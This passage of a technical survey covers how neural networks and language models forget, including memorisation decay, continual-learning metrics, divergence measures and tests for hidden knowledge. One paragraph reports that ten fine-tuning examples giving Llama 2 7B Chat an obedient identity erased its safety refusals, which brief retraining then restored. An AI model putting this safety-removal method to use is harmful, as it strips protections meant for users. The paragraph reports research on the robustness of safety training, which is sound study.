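where $a$ is a setting of the divergence and $\Sigma$ describes the spread of the data. Doubling the number of steps halves this limit, and an example far from the rest of the data raises it. But random sampling doesn't guarantee forgetting in every model. The researchers constructed a case for k-means, a method that sorts data into clusters, in which a single outlier permanently changes the clusters.

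So an example can count as forgotten under this definition while still affecting the parameters. The result also depends on the attack. A stronger attack or a little retraining might reveal information that the first attack missed.

### The forgetting baseline in language models

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, measured forgetting in language models without an attack. They trained a checkpoint once on a batch of held-out text, then returned to the ordinary training data. As training continued, they measured the share of tokens in the batch that the model predicted correctly. They call this exact memorisation, although it measures per-token accuracy, not whether the model can recite the batch.

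In a model with 2.7 billion parameters, this share fell quickly and then levelled off. The researchers call the lowest value the forgetting baseline. It was higher in larger models and hardly changed when the batch appeared at a different point in training.

However, perplexity on the batch continued to rise after accuracy had levelled off, so the model was still forgetting the batch as measured by loss, though not as measured by accuracy. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so it can rise while the true tokens remain the most probable ones.

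Tirumala and colleagues conclude that the model was becoming less confident in its exact predictions. Overfitting is another possible explanation. These models trained for many epochs on a fairly small collection of Wikipedia articles, and an overfitted model can become more confident in its wrong predictions on other text, which also raises perplexity. Calculating the loss separately for tokens that the model gets right and wrong would help to distinguish the two explanations.

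The baseline is also hard to interpret, because a language model predicts many tokens correctly in text it has never seen. Larger models predict more of them, so the baseline could rise with model size even if every model had completely forgotten the batch. The experiment needs a control in which the same checkpoint continues training without seeing the batch, but the paper doesn't report one. Training on the batch several times in a row raised the baseline by only about one percentage point, which is some evidence that part of it is memory. Eichin and colleagues also report that larger models in the Pythia family forget less.

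### How quickly injected facts fade

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, avoided part of this problem by inventing facts and recording how well the model predicted them before training on them. They wrote passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars, and added them to the training data as they continued training OLMo, a family of language models with public checkpoints. Some models were trained on a passage once, and others ten times at intervals of 100 steps, using either identical copies or paraphrases.

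The researchers then tracked the log-probability $\ell$ of a short phrase that completes a sentence about the fact. Retainability is the share of the gain that remains $t$ steps after the peak:

$$R(t)=\frac{\ell_{\text{peak}+t}-\ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}}-\ell_{\text{before}}}$$

If the log-probability is −12 before the model sees the passage, −4 at the peak and −7 later, the model has kept 5/8 of the gain, or about 63%. The peak is the highest value within 50 steps of the last presentation, because the optimiser spreads the effect of each batch over several updates. If the model learned almost nothing, the gain in the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can become very large, so the researchers removed outliers.

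Each time the model saw the passage, the probability it assigned to the fact jumped and then declined. Chang and colleagues describe the decline as a power law, fast at first and gradually slowing. Models trained with larger batches were more resistant to forgetting. The model with seven billion parameters gained more from each passage than the one with one billion, but later checkpoints gained no more than earlier ones.

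Chang and colleagues found that identical copies raised the probability more than paraphrases did, but the model forgot the copies faster. About 2,000 steps into the experiment, the remaining gains were similar. This is compatible with Jagielski and colleagues' finding that repetition slows forgetting, because they compared many copies with few and measured the time taken to fall to a fixed level, whereas Chang and colleagues measured the share of the gain that was lost. If identical copies raise a log-probability by 8 and paraphrases raise it by 5, and both gains later fall to 4, the model has kept 50% of one gain and 80% of the other, yet it predicts both facts equally well. The remaining gain is therefore worth reporting as well as the share.

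Eichin and colleagues offer a possible reason why training erodes duplicated text. They split each change in a sequence's loss into contributions from different parts of the training update:

$$\text{change in loss}=-\lVert\Phi\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos(\Phi,u)$$

Here $u$ is one part of the update, for example the part due to other training data, and $\Phi$ is the gradient of the sequence's loss, averaged over the step. This part of the update lowers the loss on the sequence when the cosine is positive and raises it when the cosine is negative.

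For memorised sequences with more than five copies, the cosine with the other training data became negative from about step 256 and kept falling. Training on the other data constantly weakened the memorisation, so the model needed further copies to restore it. For sequences with five copies or fewer, the cosine stayed near zero, and Eichin and colleagues conclude that these sequences do not need to be restored in this way.

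That conclusion needs some caution because the researchers simulated one update at each available checkpoint and approximated the optimiser's state. They also chose sequences that the *final* model could recite. This excluded any rare sequence that the model had memorised and then lost, which could make rare text look more durable than it is.

### Retention traces and the assumption of steady decay

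Fitting a decay curve means assuming that a model learns something and then gradually loses it. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, tested whether this holds for individual images. They fine-tuned two classifiers, ResNet-18 and DeiT-Small, on retinal scans and photographs of birds. After every epoch, they recorded whether the network classified each training image correctly. The resulting sequence of right and wrong answers is the image's retention trace.

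They fitted an exponential curve, $e^{-\lambda t}$, to each trace to model the chance that the network retained the image after $t$ epochs. Between 55% and 77% of the traces showed no forgetting after the network learned the image. Only 0.1% to 0.8% showed steady decay, in which the network lost the image and never recovered it. In almost all the others, the network went from right to wrong and back, which no steadily falling curve can describe. A power law and an exponential that levels off above zero also fitted poorly.

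The usual measure of fit, $R^2$ (the share of variation that the curve explains), can hide this failure. When traces without any forgetting were counted as perfect fits, the average $R^2$ was between 0.52 and 0.77, close to the share of such traces in each experiment. Among traces with at least one forgetting event, the average was between −0.08 and 0, so the curve predicted a typical trace no better than the trace's own average did.

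The rates at which the network forgets and relearns images describe these traces better. Among images that it forgot at least once, the network forgot a correctly classified image in 2% to 5% of epochs and relearned a misclassified one in 47% to 70%. With rates of 3% and 60%, the network would misclassify such an image about 5% of the time (0.03/0.63) and would usually relearn it within two epochs.

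The decay curves for injected facts could still hold, because Daga and Ramu's networks kept training on the same images and so could relearn them, whereas Chang and colleagues stopped presenting the facts. But the curves for facts are averages over many test sentences, and an average can fall smoothly while individual items rise and fall, so it is worth checking some individual traces before fitting a decay rate.

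The way an example is tested can also make it appear forgotten. Toneva and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with random changes to the images, such as masking out a patch. If they tested the altered images in each batch, some wrong answers may have come from the particular alteration rather than a change in the network. Daga and Ramu avoided this by testing unaltered images. However, they tested all images at the end of each epoch, when the network had trained on some of them moments earlier and on others almost an epoch before.

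Forgetting was less consistent between runs in this study than in the earlier one. Between runs with the same training images but different random seeds, the rank correlation of forgetting-event counts was 0.37 to 0.56. The correlation of fitted decay rates was 0.37 to 0.59 between runs of the same architecture, but only 0.19 to 0.30 between ResNet-18 and DeiT-Small. A list of fragile examples from one network therefore only roughly predicts which examples are fragile in another.

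In an earlier version of their analysis, Daga and Ramu found almost no agreement between runs. They had matched images by their position in the training list, but each run had a different list, so they were comparing unrelated images. Nothing in the output revealed the mistake. They now recommend using the same code to compare a run with itself, which should give a correlation of exactly 1.

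## Measuring what a model loses when it is trained on something new

Developers who train a model on something new usually care more about whether it keeps its earlier abilities than about particular training examples. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting, and they usually measure it by testing the model on held-out questions from earlier tasks before and after the new training.

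### Accuracy on earlier tasks

Suppose a network learns three tasks one after another, and we test it after each.

| Tasks learned so far | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Accuracy on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | – | – |
| A and B | 86% | 90% | – |
| A, B and C | 70% | 85% | 88% |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, compare the final accuracy on each earlier task with the accuracy just after the network learned it. The average difference is backward transfer:

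$$\mathrm{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks and $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. In the table, accuracy fell by 10 points on A (from 80% to 70%) and by 5 on B, so backward transfer is −7.5 points. A positive value would mean that later training had raised average accuracy on earlier tasks.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, start from the highest accuracy the network ever had on the task:

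$$f_j=\max_{l<T}R_{l,j}-R_{T,j}$$

By this measure the network forgot 16 points on A (from 86% to 70%) and 5 on B, an average of 10.5. Chaudhry and colleagues prefer the maximum because backward transfer ignores the improvement on A after the second task, and so ignores the later loss of that improvement. However, the maximum is sensitive to noise. If accuracy on a task fluctuates around a constant value with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 19 earlier results will typically be almost two points above that value, and the network will seem to have forgotten something when it hasn't.

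Measures with the same name can have different formulas. *FreeMOCA* (2026) also reports "backward transfer", but averages the differences over every later test instead of using only the last one. For our table, this gives (6 − 10 − 5)/3 = −3 points, less than half the loss that the original formula gives.

A network may forget little because it learned little in the first place. In an experiment with 20 tasks of rotated digits, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato gave each task its own small network. Backward transfer was zero, but average accuracy was only 56%. Their own method, which stores some earlier examples and adjusts any update that would raise the loss on them, reached 86% with a backward transfer of +5 points. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also measure intransigence, which is how far the network's accuracy on a task it has just learned falls short of the accuracy of a network trained on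 all the tasks together.

Measured accuracy also depends on which answers the network can choose from. Suppose a network learns to distinguish 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. A researcher can test it on the first task with only 0 and 1 as possible answers, or with all ten digits. A network that gives every image a higher score for 8 than for any earlier digit might still get everything right on the first test, but would get everything wrong on the second. Chaudhry and colleagues consider the second test more practical, because users would rarely know in advance which pair an image came from.

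### Losses hidden by gains

If a model loses 10 of 100 questions it used to answer correctly and gains 10 others, its accuracy does not change. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that this is a serious problem for factual knowledge, since learning about one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They compare the answers to each question before and after training:

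$$F=\frac{\text{number right before and wrong after}}{N}\qquad \mathrm{BT}=\frac{\text{number wrong before and right after}}{N}$$

In the example with 100 questions, sample-wise forgetting $F$ and sample-wise backward transfer $\mathrm{BT}$ are both 10%. The change in accuracy is $\mathrm{BT}-F$, so neither can be calculated from accuracy alone. Sample-wise forgetting is like counting forgetting events, but on test questions and with only two checks.

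*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) divides the losses by the number of questions the model initially got right, instead of by all $N$ questions. If the model had answered 40 of the 100 questions correctly and then lost 10, it would have lost 25% of its correct answers. This better describes how much of its ability the model lost, but it becomes unreliable when the model had few correct answers to begin with.

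Most of the tests that Harmon and colleagues use are multiple-choice, so some apparent losses are lucky guesses that did not repeat. To correct for this, they assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among $k$ options. If its accuracy is $\bar a$, the share of questions it got right by luck is

$$x=\frac{1-\bar a}{k-1}$$

With four options and 80% accuracy, the 20% of wrong answers imply about 6.7% lucky ones, because a random guess is wrong three times as often as it is right. The researchers multiply the lucky share before training by the error rate after it, and subtract the result from $F$. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% with no gains. Raw forgetting is 10%, the correction is 6.7% × 30% = 2%, and corrected forgetting is 8%. (The paper prints "about 6%" for this example, which does not follow from its formula.)

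This correction is probably too small when a model is unsure about the same questions before and after training. Suppose a model knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses the rest, which gives it 80% accuracy. If training changes nothing and the model guesses again, it will go from right to wrong on 26.7% × 1/4 × 3/4 = 5% of the questions. The formula subtracts only 6.7% × 20% = 1.3%, because it uses the 20% error rate on all questions instead of the 75% error rate on guessed questions. It would wrongly count the remaining 3.7% as forgetting.

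On the other hand, a real model may tend to pick the same option when it is unsure, and chance losses would then be rarer than the formula predicts. Harmon and colleagues also sampled the answers, so even two runs of the same model would differ on some questions. Running the original model twice and counting the apparent losses between runs would give a baseline that doesn't depend on assumptions about guessing.

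The same reasoning gives a ceiling on forgetting, since a model can't lose what it never knew:

$$F_{\max}=\max\left(\frac{k\bar a-1}{k-1},\,0\right)$$

A model with 40% accuracy on a four-option test scores only about 20% after correcting for guessing. That is the most it can lose, so a corrected loss of 10 percentage points would be half of its knowledge. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) reports this ceiling for each test with a confidence interval. It also points out that the correction multiplies differences in accuracy by $k/(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of options. On a yes-or-no test, a random fluctuation of two points in accuracy becomes four points in the corrected score.

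### What Harmon and colleagues found

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 language models with the versions they were trained from, using 12 public benchmarks that cover about 100 subject areas. They grouped these areas into nine categories, such as culture, logic and mathematics. Their main results concern different kinds of further training:

- Further training on large collections of code or mathematics caused low to moderate forgetting in most categories, and brought few gains elsewhere.
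- Training to follow instructions also caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses in culture and general knowledge. It improved mathematics.
- Training base models on worked reasoning brought larger gains in mathematics and logic, with similar losses.
- When the models could already follow instructions, a small amount of reasoning data changed little. With large amounts, the results varied too much for the researchers to identify a main cause.

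Larger models generally forgot less. Averaging a model's parameters from before and after training did not reliably reduce forgetting, although other studies had found it helpful. The researchers conclude that current training methods cause much less forgetting than earlier research would suggest.

But some of the measured forgetting was a change in how the models answered. Some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs, where the scoring software could miss them. Others replied with a number when the test required a letter. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may count knowledge as lost when the model still has it but fails to use it, and that many gains may come from better use of existing knowledge. Reading a sample of the lost questions is therefore a necessary check, and it is easy to do because the method identifies each one.

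### How far the outputs have moved

Accuracy on a finite set of questions says nothing about the rest of a model's behaviour. Another option is to measure how much the model's probabilities have changed, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an old model $\pi_0$ and a new model $\pi$, the divergence on an input $x$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

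where $y$ runs over the possible outputs. It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities, and grows as the new model assigns low probability to outputs that the old one considered likely.

A model's output probabilities can change a lot without its answers getting worse. Suppose we ask a model to name an even digit. The old model answers 2 or 4 with equal probability, while the new one answers 2 with 90% probability and 4 with 10%. The divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51, but every answer is still correct. A small change can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the probability of the right answer falls from 51% to 49% and that of a wrong answer rises from 49% to 51%, the divergence is less than 0.001, but greedy decoding now gives the wrong answer.

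Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, nevertheless found that divergence can predict forgetting. They measured divergence on inputs from the new task, because nobody can list everything a large model could do before. They measured forgetting as the fall in performance on unrelated tests. They wanted to explain why reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it generates itself, causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on answers from elsewhere.

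Their most controlled experiment used a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further on the digits only, and counted any even digit as a correct answer for an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one, so the network could solve the task with many different sets of probabilities. They then measured how far its accuracy on clothing fell, and fitted a quadratic curve to predict that drop from each of several quantities.

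| Quantity | Share of variation in forgetting explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from old to new model | 0.96 |
| KL divergence from new to old model | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability) | 0.80 |
| Change in parameters, by three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, by two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The low values for parameters show why parameter drift is a poor substitute for measuring forgetting. Some large parameter changes caused no forgetting, and some small ones caused forgetting.

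Longer training or a higher learning rate would tend to increase both divergence and forgetting, so a correlation between the two is expected. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original probabilities, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than the correlation that staying close to the old outputs protects earlier abilities, at least in this small network.

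The relationship was weaker in language models, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but the link with divergence did not always hold in their experiments. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on a test of general knowledge, supervised fine-tuning lowered its average accuracy on other tasks by 38.5 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 0.2. Those other tasks included two safety tests, so accuracy may have fallen partly because the model changed which requests it refuses, rather than because it lost knowledge. Divergence on the new task is a useful warning during training, but a researcher still needs to test the old tasks to find out what the model lost.

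Loss on ordinary text has a similar weakness. After training on instructions or code, a model often predicts web text less well, but this could mean only that it now favours certain tokens everywhere. *Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (2026) tests this by fitting a fixed adjustment to the model's final predictions and measuring how much of the increase in loss disappears. Because an adjustment fitted to a particular text will improve almost any model's predictions of it, the paper also fits one to the original model and counts only the additional improvement in the new model.

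### Forgetting as inconsistency

Sanati and colleagues argue that none of these measures isolates forgetting, because each also responds to what the model has newly learned. They set four requirements for a general definition:

- It should measure the loss of learned information, which can happen without an immediate change in performance.
- It should not count every change of belief as forgetting, or depend on whether the beliefs are correct.
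- It should include the loss of general abilities, as well as of particular training data.
- It should describe the learner, although the environment can affect how much the learner forgets.

One way to detect forgetting is to imagine that a learner trains on data it has generated itself. These data contain nothing new to the learner, so training on them should not change its predictions on average. If the predictions do change on average, the learner must have lost something.

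The learner's state, $Z$, consists of its parameters and anything else that affects its later predictions. Let $q(\text{future}\mid Z)$ be the probabilities that a learner in this state assigns to whole sequences of future data. The researchers let the learner sample data from its own predictions and train on them for $k$ steps. Averaging the resulting predictions over all the data it might have sampled gives

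$$q_k^*(\text{future})=\mathbb{E}\big[q(\text{future}\mid Z_{t+k-1})\big]$$

The learner is self-consistent if this average equals its original prediction. If not, the size of the difference is its propensity to forget:

$$\Gamma_k(t)=D\big(q(\text{future}\mid Z_{t-1})\,\|\,q_k^*(\text{future})\big)$$

where $D$ is a measure of divergence such as KL.

### A worked example with a coin

Suppose two learners predict the flips of a coin that may be biased, and both currently give heads a probability of 2/3. The first uses Bayes' rule. It began with every possible bias equally likely and has seen three heads and one tail. If it now simulates a head and learns from it, its probability of heads rises to 5/7. If it simulates a tail, the probability falls to 4/7. It simulates a head two thirds of the time, so the average is

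$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{5}{7}+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{4}{7}=\tfrac{2}{3}$$

which is where it started.

The second learner stores only one number, its probability of heads, and moves it halfway towards 1 after a head or halfway towards 0 after a tail. A simulated head raises the probability to 5/6 and a simulated tail lowers it to 1/3. The average is again 2/3, so the two learners look equally consistent if we consider only one flip. The difference appears when we compute the probability that the next two flips are both heads.

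| Learner | One head, before and after | Two heads, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 66.7% → 66.7% | 47.6% → 47.6% |
| Moves halfway | 66.7% → 66.7% | 44.4% → 50.0% |

The second learner replaces half of what it knew at every flip, so its later predictions depend too much on the flip it simulated. For sequences of two flips, the KL divergence between its predictions before and after is about 0.03, while for the Bayesian learner it is zero. The example also shows that an estimate that compares predictions for one input at a time can miss an inconsistency visible in the joint predictions for several inputs.

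### Why exact Bayesian learners do not forget

In these terms, the theorem by Sanati and colleagues about exact Bayesian learners is that $\Gamma_k(t)$ is zero for every $k$ and $t$. The core of the proof is short. Let $p(\theta)$ be the learner's current belief in a hypothesis $\theta$, such as a particular bias of the coin. After observing $x$, the belief becomes $p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)/p(x)$. The learner simulates $x$ with probability $p(x)$, so the average belief afterwards is

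$$\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(x)}=p(\theta)\sum_x p(x\mid\theta)=p(\theta)$$

The two factors of $p(x)$ cancel and the remaining probabilities add up to 1. Since the beliefs are unchanged on average, the predictions based on them are too. Repeating the argument extends the result to $k$ steps.

The result holds even if all the learner's hypotheses about the world are wrong, because the simulated data come from the learner itself. It does not hold in general for approximations to Bayes' rule, and only approximations can be computed for a large network. A learner that never updates also has a propensity of zero, so a low value doesn't mean that a learner has learned anything. Sanati and colleagues leave open whether any other useful way of learning avoids forgetting.

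They also use the definition to explain why generative models get worse when they train on their own outputs. Such training actually carries out the simulated updates, and they say that any resulting change in predictions is forgetting by definition. They acknowledge that this explanation is tautological, but the coin example shows that it is also too broad. Each simulated flip changes the Bayesian learner's prediction, but the average stays the same. If that learner trained on thousands of its own flips, it would become confident in some arbitrary bias, although its propensity to forget is zero.

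### Measuring the propensity to forget

To estimate the propensity of a real network, Sanati and colleagues make many copies of it. Each copy labels held-out inputs by sampling from its own predictions, then trains on those labels. The researchers average the copies' predictions and compare the result with the original network's. With their listed settings of 1,000 copies and 40 steps each, a single estimate takes 40,000 training updates, which is practical only for small networks.

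Forgetting was above zero in all of the deep learning experiments, including those where the data never changed. A small network's propensity to forget rose sharply when it switched to learning new classes. This agrees with the usual view of catastrophic forgetting and suggests that the estimate does measure forgetting.

They also claim that some forgetting helps a network learn. They varied momentum, a setting that carries part of each update over into the next, while training a network on 40 data points. More momentum caused more forgetting, but the network learned fastest at an intermediate to high value of 0.9. When they compared four kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10, the ResNet was the most accurate and forgot the most.

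This evidence does not show that the forgetting itself was useful. Momentum affects training in other ways, and the four classifiers differ in much more than how much they forget. In the momentum experiment, the researchers measured learning speed by how quickly the training loss fell, so a network that rapidly memorised its 40 points would count as a fast learner.

The definition separates forgetting from performance. A network can improve on every test and still have a high propensity to forget, and a justified change in its predictions does not count as forgetting. Unlike accuracy on a list of tasks, the definition also applies to any learner that makes predictions.

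But the propensity describes what the learner would lose on average if it trained on its own predictions, and a developer usually wants to know what it lost in its actual training. The propensity also combines the learner's entire behaviour into one number. If a model stops recalling somebody's birthplace, a researcher could not tell from a higher $\Gamma_k(t)$ which fact had gone, and the effect of one fact could be too small to notice. An interpretability researcher who wants to trace a particular loss would do better to start from the questions that the model answered correctly before the new training and incorrectly after it.

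## Telling erased knowledge from hidden knowledge

When a model stops answering a question correctly after new training, the training may have erased the answer from its parameters, or the answer may still be there but hidden, so that the model produces something else. The output can be the same in both cases. The difference matters to a developer who wants to restore the ability, because hidden knowledge may return after a little training, while erased knowledge has to be learned again. It also matters to someone who asked a company to delete their records, because the deletion has failed if the records are only hidden.

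A language model can answer a question wrongly even though it still contains the right information. The model gives every possible next token a score, and greedy decoding picks the highest. Suppose a question asks for someone's hometown, and the correct answer, "Boston", scores 10. The other cities in the old training data score about 4, and "Lyon", which appears only in the new data, scores 3. Further training then adds 8 to every new city's score, including Lyon's, whatever the question. Lyon now scores 11, so the model gives the wrong answer. But Boston still scores about 6 points higher than any other old city, so the model has retained the information about this person's hometown.

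### Four tests for hidden knowledge

The simplest test is to change the prompt. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan as showing that a different prompt can restore abilities a language model seems to have lost.

Another test is to retrain the model briefly on part of the material it seems to have forgotten, then question it on the rest. If the answers to the rest can't be worked out from the retrained part, any that return must have survived in the model.

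Researchers can also retrain the model on the forgotten material itself and measure how quickly it relearns. They compare the number of steps with the number needed by a model that never learned the material:

$$\text{saving}=1-\frac{\text{steps to relearn}}{\text{steps to learn for the first time}}$$

If relearning takes 50 steps and first-time learning takes 400, the saving is 87.5%.

Finally, researchers can use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from the model's internal activations. For example, a probe might identify a person's hometown from the activations even though the model outputs the wrong city.

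Each test can be wrong in both directions:

| Test | Why it may find knowledge that did not survive | Why it may miss knowledge that did |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompt | The prompt gives away part of the answer | Nobody tried the right prompt |
| Brief retraining | The retraining teaches the answer afresh | The retraining was too short or caused more forgetting |
| Relearning speed | Related knowledge makes the material easy to learn | The model first has to undo a strong suppression |
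| Probe | The probe learned the answer from its own training data | The probe cannot read the form in which the model stores the information |

Running the same test on a model that never learned the material would reveal most of the errors in the middle column. If a probe identifies the hometown equally well in that model, its success is not evidence that the memory survived.

Another weakness of probes is that they can find information the model does not use. To check for this, researchers can alter the information inside the model and see whether the output changes, or find another task in which the model needs it.

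### Recovery after brief retraining

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for a fall in performance that leaves the underlying knowledge in the model. They invented people with six attributes each, such as a birthday and a university. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then on questions and answers about the same people. When they trained it further on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

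The researchers then took checkpoints from throughout training, retrained each one for a single epoch on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy after retraining stayed near 100% for checkpoints from the 150 steps in which the model seemed to forget almost everything. It was still 96% for the checkpoint from the end of training on the new people, which scored only about 20% without retraining. The retraining could restore the model's ability to answer such questions but could not supply a birthday that appeared only in the other half, so this is strong evidence that nearly all the facts had survived.

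Zheng and colleagues also tested safety training, with less conclusive results. Llama 2 7B Chat refused all the harmful requests in a standard test. After the researchers trained it on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity, its safety score fell from 100% to 0%. Training on refusals of ten other harmful requests brought the score back to about 99%. However, refusing is one general behaviour, so ten examples might be enough to teach it afresh. Giving the same ten refusals to a version of the model without safety training would test this.

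Zheng and colleagues explain spurious forgetting as a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a particular task. They write task performance as the sum of task alignment and underlying knowledge. The product of the two would fit their results better, because a model that has all the facts but no task alignment gets almost every question wrong.

### What hides the old facts

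Palit and colleagues looked for the mechanism that hides old facts. They trained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. A's cities and employers came from one half of the possible answers to each question, and B's came from the other half. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

Recall of the facts about A fell to 12%. It then partly recovered, although A never reappeared in training, before slowly declining. At the lowest point, the model still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in A's half for 86% of the facts, as with Boston in the example. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall only declined slowly.

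A simplified model explains this pattern. It represents each fact by a key, a list of numbers that stands for the question:

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

All keys share the part $\mu$, since questions about hometowns resemble each other, while $e_i$ is specific to one fact. The setting $\alpha$ controls how much the keys have in common. The network turns each key into an internal state $h_i$ and reads the answer from it. During training on new facts, the internal state of an old fact $a$ changes at a rate of approximately

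$$\dot h_a\approx-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error gradient over the new facts. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the particular old fact, so all the old states move together and keep their positions relative to one another. If all the new answers come from the same half, the errors push in the same direction and the common shift is large. If they come from both halves, the errors largely cancel.

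The recovery depends on normalisation, a step that rescales every internal state to a fixed length, so a large common shift shrinks the part of the state specific to each fact. This helps at first, because the specific parts for the new people point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new people individually, the shift weakens correct answers, so training reduces it and many old facts become readable again. Without normalisation, the old facts in the simplified model never came back. Smaller changes specific to each fact also accumulate, and they cause the slow decline because training does not reverse them.

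To test this explanation in the transformer, the researchers averaged the change in output scores over all of A's facts about the same attribute, then subtracted this average from each fact's scores. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. A single average for all hometowns can't supply each person's hometown, so the individual answers must have come from the model.

They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text, using 422 real facts, 87% of which it recalled before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on new facts about either invented people or little-known real products, without showing it the old facts again. They then calculated the change in each weight matrix and removed the largest single direction of that change.

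| New facts | Training steps | Recall of old facts | After removing the largest direction | After removing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

This edit avoids the main weakness of retraining because it uses no old facts, so it cannot teach them again. But it also removes some of what the model learned about the new facts, so it might do no more than stopping training earlier would. Palit and colleagues tested this by comparing edited and unedited models with equal accuracy on the new products. At 34% accuracy, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited model recalled 73%.

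With real products, recall of the old facts never recovered during training, even after the model had learned every new fact. The researchers suggest that the common shift remained useful because a type of product hints at its manufacturer. Anyone who waited for further training to bring the old facts back would have wrongly concluded that they were gone.

A rise in recall can be equally misleading. In the first 25 to 30 steps, recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93%, although the model had not trained on them again. In every case that improved, the model had already ranked the correct answer above the other possible answers, but had ranked a continuation that was not an answer even higher.

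These results come from one pretrained model, and the researchers chose new answers that did not overlap with the old ones. They expect recovery during training to be weaker with real data.

### Changes in the output embeddings

Training can also push old tokens down at the output layer. Each token has an output embedding, a row of numbers that the model multiplies with its internal state $h$ to get the token's score. For one prediction, the gradient for the row of token $t$ is

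$$(p_t-\mathbf{1}[t=y])\,h$$

where $p_t$ is the token's probability, and the second term is 1 if $t$ is the correct token $y$ and 0 otherwise. When a model trains on Korean text, most English tokens are almost never correct, so nearly every step lowers their scores slightly. These gradients are tiny but consistent. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, so it turns them into full-sized steps.

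In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) measured how much forgetting this causes. They trained several models on 40 million tokens of Korean, then repeated the training with some parameters frozen at their original values. They defined forgetting as the average rise in loss on English text and code. They first froze the output-embedding parameters with the smallest typical gradients, which belong mainly to tokens that are rare in the new text. This removed 31.3% to 51.0% of the forgetting in five settings, and the models learned Korean at least as well as they did without freezing. Freezing the same number of parameters in the body of the network removed 0.4% to 12.3%. These ranges exclude a sixth setting, in which the smallest model collapsed at the chosen learning rate.

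Developers can prevent much of this forgetting without the original data. Raising Adam's epsilon for the output layer alone, which shrinks updates where gradients are tiny, reduced the forgetting by 39.4% to 67.9% in seven stable settings.

Han and colleagues tried repairing the output embeddings after training, but recovered less than 5% of the forgetting. If between a third and a half of the lost ability had only been hidden, with the body of the network still representing English perfectly well, these repairs should have brought that share back. Han and colleagues found that one part of the change in these rows compensates for the drift, so undoing the drift alone leaves the compensation with nothing to offset.

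A failed repair doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Palit and colleagues restored many old facts by editing the attention and feed-forward matrices and leaving the output embeddings alone. Han and colleagues did not use probes or measure relearning speed, so their percentages measure how much forgetting a developer can prevent at this site but don't show how much knowledge remains hidden.

### Fast suppression and slow drift

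In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long hidden knowledge lasts. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand into any of, say, six equivalent pairs of lower-level symbols. Four rounds of expansion give a sequence of 16 tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only three of the six expansions for each symbol, so there were no new rules to learn.

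The models soon stopped generating the deleted expansions, which had made up half of their output. To test whether the models still recognised these expansions, the researchers replaced an allowed expansion in a sequence with a deleted equivalent and compared the models' internal states. The states remained almost identical until the models had trained for orders of magnitude more steps. A probe gave the same result, and it could not have learned the deleted expansions from its own training data because the researchers had fitted it only on allowed ones.

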